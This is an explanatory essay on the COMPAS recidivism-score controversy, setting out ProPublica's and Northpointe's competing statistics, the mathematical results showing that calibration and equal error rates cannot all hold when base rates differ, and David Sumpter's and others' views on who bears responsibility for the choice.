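# David Sumpter on COMPAS and why no risk score can meet every test of fairness

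## The COMPAS dispute and two meanings of an unbiased score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts in several American states have consulted its scores when deciding on bail or sentences. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, after comparing the scores of thousands of people in one Florida county with their later criminal records. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that the same data showed no such bias. Academic researchers soon joined the dispute because it also applied to other risk scores. The two sides had different definitions of an unbiased score, and a score that meets one will usually fail the other.

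David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University in Sweden, discussed COMPAS in *Outnumbered* (2018), a popular book about the algorithms that score people and choose what they see. Sumpter generally plays down claims about algorithms. In an interview with Uppsala University, *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of a bacterium* (2018), he said reports of what they can achieve are "rather exaggerated". Brian Clegg, reviewing the book for Popular Science Books (2018), says Sumpter often builds a model that simulates an algorithm and uses it to show how feeble the real one is. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book concludes with a call to address human biases.

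In its catalogue entry for *Outnumbered*, Macmillan asks whether algorithms designed to find criminals make terrible mistakes. The book's sixth chapter is titled "Impossibly Unbiased". COMPAS is a more awkward case than a product whose advertised claims fail when tested, because it does predict reoffending to some degree, and the dispute is over who is harmed by its mistakes.

### The tool and its use in court

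COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, and Tim Brennan, a statistics professor from the University of Colorado, founded Northpointe in 1989. They sold it in 2011 to Constellation Software of Toronto, and it is now called Equivant. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that started the dispute, reports that Brennan wanted to improve on an older Canadian score, the Level of Service Inventory, with a tool that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes.

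The scores come from 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records. The questionnaire covers whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, how often the defendant got into fights at school, and whether the defendant agrees with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal". None of the questions are about race.

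Leaving race out does not settle whether the score is biased, because many of the answers vary with race. Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness: "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down." Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the calculations secret, so outsiders cannot see how much weight each answer carries and can only compare the scores with what happened afterwards.

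In Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica studied COMPAS, each defendant assessed before trial received at least three risk scores: for reoffending in general, for violence, and for failing to appear in court. The dispute is mostly about the general score. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial.

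Wisconsin used the tool at every step from sentencing to parole. Judges there were not supposed to give longer sentences for higher scores. But in 2013 one judge, James Babler, looked at the scores of a man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", and threw out a plea deal. He imposed two years in state prison instead of the year in county jail that the prosecutor had recommended.

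### ProPublica's audit

Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out what the reporters did with them. They dropped scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then matched these people by name and date of birth to county criminal records running to April 1, 2016. (The matching was imperfect: a random check of 400 cases turned up errors in 3.75% of them.)

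Recidivism, or reoffending, meant a new criminal charge within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. The two-year window came from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. A charge is an imperfect stand-in for a crime.

For the central part of the audit the reporters kept the 7,214 people with two full years of records. They also merged the medium and high bands, so that anyone with a score of 5 or more counted as higher risk. Their reason was a line in Northpointe's guide saying that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Sorting everyone by label and by outcome gives four cells:

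| All 7,214 defendants | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| Reoffended | 1,216 | 2,035 |

Most of the figures in the dispute are fractions taken from a table like this one, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

- The **base rate** is the share of the whole group that reoffended: 3,251 of 7,214, or 45%.
- The **false positive rate** looks only at people who did not reoffend, and is the share of them labelled higher risk: 1,282 of 3,963, or 32%.
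- The **false negative rate** looks only at people who did reoffend, and is the share of them labelled low risk: 1,216 of 3,251, or 37%.
- The **positive predictive value** looks only at people labelled higher risk, and is the share of them who reoffended: 2,035 of 3,317, or 61%.

*Machine Bias* used that last figure to describe COMPAS as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". The comparison is a bit unfair, because a coin tossed for each of these defendants would have a positive predictive value of about 45%, the base rate, and COMPAS classified 65% of people correctly overall.

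Testing for bias means calculating these fractions for each group and comparing them. A score has **equal error rates** if the false positive rate is the same in every group and so is the false negative rate. It has **predictive parity** if the positive predictive value is the same in every group. **Calibration** is a finer version of predictive parity that requires each score from 1 to 10 to correspond to the same reoffending rate in every group, with no cut-off between low and higher risk.

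*Machine Bias* opens with an example of a false positive and one of a false negative. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and a scooter, together worth $80. COMPAS rated her high risk, but two years later she had no new charges. Vernon Prater, who is white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS rated him low risk, but he later broke into a warehouse and received an eight-year sentence. The evidence for the charge of bias is in the counts of these errors by race rather than in this pair, because any imperfect score will produce both errors among people of every race, and a reporter could have found a pair that ran the other way.

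| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

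Among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have been labelled low risk. The violence score had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age band who had similar criminal histories and charges and the same record over the following two years.

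### How firm the error rates are

*A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, an analysis for the Washington Post by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), put the false positive rates for the same county at 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. These figures differ from the others because the analysis used a different sample.

ProPublica's 45% and 23% come from the table above, which covers 6,150 Black and white defendants. Its regression also needed details of the charge that had led to each score, so for that ProPublica used a smaller set of 6,172 people of all races, of whom 5,278 were Black or white. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers who disputed the accusation of bias, used the same set in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). Among defendants who did not reoffend, their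 table shows 641 false positives out of 1,514 Black defendants (42%) and 282 out of 1,281 white defendants (22%). The Post's analysis covered "about 5,000 defendants", and its other percentages also fit this smaller set.

The choice of cut-off between low and higher risk does not explain away the racial gap in false positive rates. Flores and colleagues complained that ProPublica had forced a three-band score into two, and said the accepted practice is to test both cut-offs, counting the medium band once as higher risk and once as low. When only scores of 8 to 10 count as higher risk, false positive rates in their sample fall to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, while false negative rates rise to 62% and 80%. They present this as a somewhat different pattern. Fewer people are wrongly classed as higher risk, but the ratio between the races grows from about two to one to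 nearly three to one. ProPublica had run the same check and reported false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

They also objected that Northpointe had developed the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, but ProPublica had tested them on people awaiting trial. This seems a better complaint against Broward County than against ProPublica, which audited the tool as the county used it.

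*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's two-year file mistakenly contains too many reoffenders, and that applying a proper cut-off to the screening dates lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change. The surplus reoffenders all fall in the bottom row of the four-cell table, while the false positive rate uses only the top row. The false negative rate uses the bottom row, but it changes only if the surplus people had noticeably different scores from the other reoffenders. The positive predictive value uses both rows, so if the error rates stay the same, the lower base rate reduces it from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding more or less intact and does more damage to the kind of figure Northpointe relied on.

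### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe rejected the findings in a letter before ProPublica published them, and later published its own analysis of the data. In its summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objects to the choice of measure. It argues that, using "the correct classification statistics", the data do not support a claim of racial bias, and the scales for general and violent reoffending are equally accurate for Black and white defendants. The full title of the response includes Northpointe's two standards, "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity".

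Accuracy equity means that a score ranks Black and white defendants equally well. The test pairs a person who reoffended with someone of the same race who did not, and measures how often the reoffender has the higher score. There was hardly any disagreement about whether COMPAS met this standard. ProPublica's version of the test gave 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Flores and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 69% and 70%.

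Predictive parity holds less exactly. In ProPublica's table, the positive predictive values are 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. In the smaller sample, they are 65% and 59%. The direction of the gap supports Northpointe's case, because Black defendants labelled higher risk reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. If COMPAS had been exaggerating the risk that Black defendants posed, those Black defendants should have reoffended less often.

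The clearest evidence for Northpointe comes from the Post analysis, which looked at each score separately. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended, and the rates were also close at the other nine scores. The Post team calculated these two percentages from ProPublica's data. The scores also helped predict who would reoffend, as 81% of people with the highest score did, compared with 22% of those with the lowest.

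Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain the company's position that a judge can read a score of seven the same way whoever the defendant is. This is a strong practical argument because the judge at a bail hearing has the score but not the outcome, and so needs to know what a seven means. The false positive rate, by contrast, is calculated among people who did not reoffend, and nobody can identify them until two years have passed.

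Flores and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion by applying the standards that psychologists and educators use to check tests for bias. They predicted new arrests from the COMPAS score, age, sex and race, and found that race made no statistically significant difference once the score was in the model. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing.

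They are plainly right to complain that ProPublica concluded the score worked differently for the two races partly from a result that missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of over 10,000 people. Their larger charge, that ProPublica never properly tested for bias, is weaker. They assume that a score is biased only if it predicts differently for different groups, which was the point in dispute.

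### How both sides' figures can be right

The two sides used regressions to answer different questions. ProPublica compared people with the same later record and found that Black defendants had received higher scores. Flores and colleagues compared people with the same score and found that Black defendants did not go on to have significantly more arrests. Flores and colleagues thought ProPublica had reversed its variables, since a score comes before the behaviour it predicts. ProPublica's model would indeed be odd as an account of what causes what, but it is a sensible way to compare people who behaved alike, and the false positive rate makes the same comparison.

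ProPublica counted 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher risk but who did not reoffend. They were 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the white defendants who did not, which makes the tool look heavily biased against Black people. But the same people were 37% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk and 41% of the white defendants given that label, so on this measure the small disparity is against white defendants.

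The two comparisons give different results because the share of defendants labeled higher-risk and the share who reoffended both differ by race. COMPAS gave the higher-risk label to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, in a county where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new charge within two years. A group with more higher-risk labels will tend to have more mistaken ones, and fewer people who neither reoffended nor got the label. Corbett-Davies and colleagues go further and call the imbalance that ProPublica found mathematically guaranteed if scores mean the same thing for both races and Black defendants reoffend at a higher rate.

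## Why the fairness tests cannot all be met

The guarantee comes from arithmetic on the four-cell table. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) wrote it as one equation linking the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR). The derivation starts with a group of N people.

1. In this group, pN people reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) people higher risk.
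2. Among everyone labelled higher risk, a share PPV reoffend and a share 1 − PPV do not. For each correct label there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying this by the number of correct labels gives the number of false positives.
3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who did not reoffend, which is (1 − p)N. The N cancels.

The result is:

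FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds however the labels were assigned, whether by COMPAS, a better algorithm or a judge going by instinct.

Suppose that in each of two groups 60% of the people labelled higher risk reoffend, and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 51.4% and 39.4%, as in Broward County. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

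| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended | 514 | 394 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk (65%) | 334 | 256 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 223 | 171 |
| Did not reoffend, total | 486 | 606 |
| False positive rate | 46% | 28% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so more of its members are correctly labelled high risk. If the ratio of correct to mistaken high-risk labels is fixed, more of its members are also mistakenly labelled high risk. Since Group A has fewer people who did not reoffend, a larger share of them are mislabelled.

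In this example group A's false positive rate is 1.6 times group B's. In Broward County the rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants, so the difference in base rates does not account for the whole gap. The rest comes from the false negative rates, which are equal in the example but were 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. The slightly higher positive predictive value for Black defendants reduced the gap. Predictive parity would therefore have made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable, but the equation does not show that the imbalance had to be as large as the one ProPublica found.

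### What has to give

Chouldechova (2017) states, in a longer version of the paper, that when base rates differ, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates. People often shorten this to the claim that predictive parity rules out equal false positive rates, which is wrong because the false negative rates can differ instead.

In the example, a county could lower group A's false positive rate to 28% and keep the positive predictive value at 60%, but the tool would then miss 60% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 35% of group B's. The county could do this by removing the higher-risk label at random from about four in ten of the people in group A who have it, which would deliberately make the tool worse for group A. It could not raise group B's false positive rate to 46% instead, because even if the tool flagged every reoffender in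 group B, a positive predictive value of 60% would allow a false positive rate of only 43%.

The county could also make both error rates the same across the two groups, at 28% and 35%, and give up predictive parity. A higher-risk label would then mean a 71% chance of reoffending in group A and 60% in group B, so a judge could not interpret the label the same way for everyone.

There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the equation allows equal error rates. If the higher-risk label is never wrong, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. The second exception does not apply to COMPAS, because about four in ten of its higher-risk labels were wrong.

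### From labels to scores

This equation concerns a single cut-off, whereas Northpointe's best evidence was about calibration. A calibrated score does not necessarily have predictive parity at every cut-off. Chouldechova wrote that it did in the 2016 version of her paper, but corrected this in the 2017 version.

Suppose that in both groups 50% of people with a score of 5 reoffend, and 80% of people with a score of 10. If half the higher-risk people in one group score 5 and half score 10, 65% of them will reoffend. If four of the higher-risk people in the other group score 5 for every one who scores 10, 56% will. The score is perfectly calibrated, but the higher-risk label does not have predictive parity. More of the Black defendants labelled higher risk in Broward County had high scores, which may explain why they reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label.

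*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for turning calibrated scores into labels that have predictive parity. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in positive predictive value is at most twice the largest calibration error. Labels made this way still cannot have equal error rates when base rates differ, because Chouldechova's equation applies to them too.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a separate result for scores without a cut-off. They treat a score as a probability, and consider three conditions:

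- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group whom the tool gives a 70% chance of reoffending, 70% do reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of equal error rates that average people's scores instead of counting how many people fall on the wrong side of a cutoff. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

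Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. Calibration means that the group's average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − x + y is zero. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so every reoffender has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%.

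Kleinberg and colleagues show that when groups have equal base rates, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the shared base rate as their score. A judge could not use that score to tell one defendant from another. More informative scores may also meet the conditions, but equal base rates do not guarantee that they will.

Summaries of the theorem tend to miss that a calibrated score can still lead to decisions with equal error rates, if the decision-makers use a different cut-off for each group. The decisions themselves then lose predictive parity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with working out in 2021 the conditions under which scores that allow equal error rates exist.

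### The price of equal error rates

Sumpter's chapter seems to reach the result through this choice between one standard for everyone and separate standards by race. Atila Iamarino, in a Goodreads review of *Outnumbered*, says that Sumpter starts from the algorithm's more frequent mistakes about Black defendants and traces them to its calibration. Sumpter then shows that, because recorded reoffending is higher among Black defendants, an algorithm that avoided this pattern of mistakes would have to treat the races differently and would be less accurate. According to Iamarino, Sumpter does not say which option is right.

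Another reader, Fabio Ismerim, concluded that a well-calibrated algorithm without significant bias is impossible, "at least currently". That qualification is misleading because, when base rates differ between groups, more data or a better model would not remove the conflict unless the model could predict everyone's behaviour with certainty.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, who wrote the Washington Post analysis, later estimated how much accuracy a county would lose by meeting a fairness requirement. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), they looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining a fixed share of defendants. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is a single cut-off for everyone. They proved that if false positive rates must be equal across races, the best rule generally has a separate cut-off for each race. A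 court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

They tested this on 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. The outcome they predicted was an arrest for a violent crime within two years, so their percentages can't be compared with those for reoffending in general. They trained their own risk model, without race as an input, and it ranked defendants slightly more accurately than COMPAS. They assumed the county would detain 30% of defendants.

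With a single cut-off, the county would detain 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that moving the cut-off up or down does not necessarily close such a gap. In its simulation of 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%, the gap in error rates remained at every cut-off.

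Separate cut-offs for each race would equalise the false positive rates in Broward County, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7%. About 14% of the people detained would be white defendants whom the single cut-off would have released, because the cut-off for white defendants would be lowered. They estimate that detaining the same proportion of each race would raise violent crime by 9%, and that 17% of detainees would be defendants whom the single cut-off would have released.

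Some of this harm comes from holding the number of detainees fixed. A county could raise the cut-off for Black defendants and leave the cut-off for white defendants unchanged. It would then detain no additional low-risk people, but violent crime would rise by more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates also leave out long-term effects. The 7% figure, however, covers only equal false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a method by Hardt and colleagues that also equalises false negative rates, by leaving some decisions partly to chance.

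Chouldechova's work gives some idea of what a county would gain by equalising false positive rates. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average racial difference in sentences among people who do not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if the label added a year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not. Equal false positive rates would remove that difference overall, but it could remain for particular kinds of defendant. Chouldechova found that the gap in Broward County persisted even among people charged with misdemeanours who had few prior offences.

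### Allowing small gaps

All of these results require exact equality, which few courts would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They did not explore how much deviation "nearly" allows in practice.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) report in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models can nearly equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value across groups at once, even with moderate differences in base rates and a small tolerance for gaps. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. They note that gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. Someone who knows the base rates and chooses a tolerance can calculate which combinations of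 error rates are possible, which the paper calls the fairness region. They also found that such models are often easier to find when there are only a few places to fill, such as a limited number of loans or job interviews.

The example with groups A and B suggests how far this would help with COMPAS. If the positive predictive values may differ by 5 points around 60%, and the false negative rates by 5 points around 35%, the false positive rates can come as close as 40% and 32%. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 18 points between 46% and 28%, but it is still more than the 5 points allowed. If every measure may differ by 10 points, all three tests can be met.

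Labelling fewer people also narrows the gap, which helps to explain what Bell and colleagues found about limited places. If the tool labelled only 15% of reoffenders in each group as higher risk, with the positive predictive value still at 60%, the false positive rates would be 11% and 6.5%. All three measures would be within 5 points, but people in group A who did not reoffend would still be 1.6 times as likely as those in group B to be labelled higher risk. A tool can therefore look fairer under a tolerance set in percentage points simply because it labels fewer people. ProPublica's complaint was largely about the ratio, which grew in Broward County when the cut-off went up.

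*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a more precise limit on approximate fairness. It concerns two racial gaps in a calibrated score, one in the average score of people who reoffend and one in the average score of everyone else. The average of these gaps, weighted by how common each outcome is, must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. If the base rates differ by 12 points and the scores miss the outcome by 0.4 on average, which is plausible for a tool like COMPAS, the gaps must average at least about 5 points. That allows the kind of compromise Bell and colleagues have in mind, but a county that wanted smaller gaps would need better predictions, closer base rates, or a less well calibrated score.

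All of this treats the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* instead lets people change their behaviour in response to the rule that classifies them. In its model, predictive parity and equal error rates can hold together, even when the groups face different costs and the decision-maker has different information about each. This is consistent with Chouldechova's equation, which implies that if the positive predictive values and both error rates are equal, and the tool still makes mistakes of both kinds, the base rates must be equal too. The rule therefore has to change people's behaviour so that the groups' base rates become equal. For COMPAS, defendants would have to change whether they reoffend because of how courts use the score.

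## What the conflict says about bias and accountability

If a score cannot meet every reasonable test of fairness, somebody has to decide which tests matter most. Sumpter seems to draw a conclusion of this kind from COMPAS, by roughly these steps:

1. Calibration and equal error rates are both reasonable tests of fairness, and COMPAS could not meet both.
2. Mathematics does not show which of them a court should prefer.
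3. People therefore have to choose, and they are responsible for the choice.

Atila Iamarino's review of *Outnumbered* supports the first step, and its report that Sumpter does not pick a side fits the second. Jakub Bandoch (2021), a doctoral researcher in the social sciences in Poland, gives better evidence for the second in *Algorytmy kontra ludzie*, a review of the Polish translation. According to Bandoch, Sumpter reminds readers that mathematical models can never be the final argument for or against something, though this point comes in a discussion of election forecasts.

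The third step is an inference from Sumpter's remarks elsewhere. In the 2018 interview, Uppsala University asked whether researchers bear any responsibility for building algorithms that can serve questionable purposes. Sumpter called this "an interesting question" and described a workshop on how mathematicians could take more responsibility for making sure their knowledge improves society. Uppsala University's announcement, *Math for social activism* (2018), dates the workshop to 4 and 5 June. A year later, Sumpter spoke at a second workshop, in Leeds. Its programme, Interaktive Demokratie's *2nd Workshop on Mathematics for Social Activism, University of Leeds, UK* (2019), lists his talk as "The Dangers of Algorithms: Real and imagined". All of this concerns the people who build algorithms, and leaves open how much responsibility falls on a county that buys one or a judge who reads its scores.

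"Usually the problem is that the algorithms pick up our biases from the beginning," Sumpter told Uppsala University. He gave the example of a program trained on large amounts of text. When asked to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ...", it proposed "housewife", because the texts were written by people and mostly put women in the home. Another Uppsala University page, *Outnumbered by algorithms*, makes the same point about racist and sexist posts online.

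The impossibility result is a separate problem, because the tests can conflict even if every record is accurate and nobody involved is prejudiced. Removing human bias from the data would resolve the conflict only if the bias had created the difference in base rates.

### Coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) rejects the first step of the argument. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he considers eleven statistical tests and argues that calibration within groups is the only one that fairness might require. He describes a perfectly fair way of making predictions and checks which tests it fails, because fairness can't require passing those tests.

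In his example, everyone in a population receives a random weighted coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

Hedden then supposes that each room holds 20 people and that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

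| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Landed heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins landed heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins landed tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

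The algorithm is calibrated but fails the other ten tests, because most coins in room A are strongly weighted one way or the other, while those in room B are all close to even and so harder to predict. The impossibility result does not explain these failures, since the base rates are equal.

Hedden's example is a problem for Northpointe as well as for ProPublica, because the algorithm in it fails predictive parity, among other tests. It also fails accuracy equity, which is not on Hedden's list. Someone whose coin landed heads scores higher than someone whose coin landed tails 80% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, counting ties as half. If the argument works, fairness requires neither accuracy equity nor predictive parity, the two standards in the title of Northpointe's response, and the company has to rely on the calibration figures in the Washington Post analysis.

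Hedden argues for calibration on the ground that a score should mean the same thing whatever group a person belongs to, which is also the argument that supported Northpointe. He thinks fairness may require only that people with the same score have the predicted outcome at the same rate in every group, whatever that rate is. This suits COMPAS, since its scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities.

Hedden thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness. An algorithm may also need to be blind to group membership, but it can't always be both calibrated and blind. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only way to give calibrated scores is to use the room each coin is in. In that case, Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness.

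An obvious objection is that race is nothing like a randomly assigned room. Hedden agrees that race is the basis of historical oppression and affects people's behavior and their records. He answers that a single counterexample is enough to show that fairness does not require passing a given test. He also offers a version without coins, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts whether real people will reoffend. Their circumstances may well be the result of injustice, but they are assigned to the two rooms at random. The error rates may still differ between the rooms, though nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room.

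The best reply is probably *People Are Not Coins* (2022), by Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues. The label on a coin is information about that coin, whereas a tool like COMPAS judges a defendant by what happened to other people with similar answers. The researchers argue that this difference matters morally, so a test that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for predictions about people based on data from others. The reply works well against the coin example but seems weaker against the second version, where the algorithm can use ordinary data about people.

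But even the second version rules out an unfair cause only because people are assigned to the rooms by chance. Race was not assigned at random in Broward County, so the same gap in error rates could have an unfair cause there. Hedden accepts that failing one of the other tests may be some evidence of unfairness. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist on the other side of the debate, takes a similar view. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) recalls that he and his co-authors had defended equal error rates in a textbook as a meaningful measure, but held that all such measures are at best diagnostics and should never be constraints a system must satisfy.

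So the first step of Sumpter's argument needs weakening, because unequal error rates are a reason to investigate COMPAS but don't by themselves show that it is unfair. The third step holds, because a county with a perfectly calibrated score still has to decide how to use it. Hedden points out that the unfairness may lie in the decisions or in the background conditions of society, and mentions separate cut-offs for different groups as one possible remedy. Whoever set those cut-offs would be choosing how to use the score.

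### Charges are not crimes

Calibration also has a weakness, because Angwin and colleagues could measure reoffending only by new charges. Anyone can see that the program's answer in Sumpter's word comparison example is wrong, but nobody can check COMPAS scores against a list of crimes actually committed. If police are more likely to catch people of one race, the records will exaggerate that group's base rate.

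Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants in Broward County committed another crime within two years, but that the authorities charged about 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would then be close to 51% and 39%, the actual figures in ProPublica's data. Nobody knows the real rates of undetected crime, and there is no particular reason to think the invented ones are right, but they would produce much the same records.

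In that case the best evidence for Northpointe would fail, because Black and white defendants with the same score would have similar chances of a new charge but very different chances of committing a new crime. Among defendants with a score of seven, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants had a new charge. If the chance of being caught did not depend on the score, about 71% of those Black defendants and 91% of those white defendants would have committed a new crime.

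The racial gap in false positive rates would also be wider than ProPublica reported, because many of the white defendants counted as false positives would be people who reoffended without being charged. On the same assumptions, the rates would be about 39% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 23% in the records. Since the true base rates would be equal, the impossibility result would no longer rule out a score that met all the tests.

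Unequal policing of minor offences probably doesn't explain all of the racial difference in recorded crime. Charges for violence probably depend less on where police patrol, because victims report many of the crimes, and ProPublica found a similar racial gap in the errors of the violence score. An article in The New Atlantis traces the conflict between the tests to racial differences in arrest and sentencing rates. That is correct as a description of the records, but it leaves open how much of the difference comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

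Researchers often use ProPublica's data as a standard test for new fairness methods and treat its labels as a true record of who reoffended. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao and colleagues argue that pretrial data of this kind can contain many measurement biases and errors, so a method's success on the data is weak evidence of what would happen to real defendants. Their warning applies to nearly every figure in the COMPAS dispute, including estimates of how much violent crime would increase if error rates were made equal.

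Bandoch thinks Sumpter neglects this side of the subject. In his review, he praises *Outnumbered* for explaining its methods and says social scientists can learn from its account of how algorithms work. But he says Sumpter seems not to notice the complexity of social life, and calls this the book's greatest flaw. He writes that Sumpter looks behind the scenes only of the algorithms and finds nothing disturbing there. Bandoch also objects that Sumpter cites almost exclusively research that agrees with his own results, and that the final chapter draws on how Sumpter's family and friends use technology.

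Bandoch aims this criticism at the book's general verdict on technology and mentions COMPAS only in passing. It partly fits the COMPAS chapter. As Iamarino reports it, Sumpter explains the arithmetic behind the unequal mistakes, but a sociologist would want to know what produced the records. Still, Sumpter must know that society is a source of bias, because he told Uppsala University that algorithms learn prejudice from people. He was talking about language, but the point applies more strongly to a score that depends on what police and prosecutors do.

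### Fairness as a stand-in for justice

Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts using a score with identical error rates for every race could still jail people before trial for crimes they had not committed. Critics call this "precrime" and argue that it fails to treat people as responsible for their own actions. A defendant may also be unable to understand or challenge the score, and detention burdens communities where many people are already in prison. Narayanan does not take a side on pretrial detention. He objects that comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from what the state owes any defendant.

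Narayanan thinks fairness became the main concern partly because it is convenient. It gives statisticians and computer scientists a clean problem they can solve without studying courts, and it gives companies something to advertise. Vendors of hiring software, for example, tell clients that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers check whether the products predict job performance.

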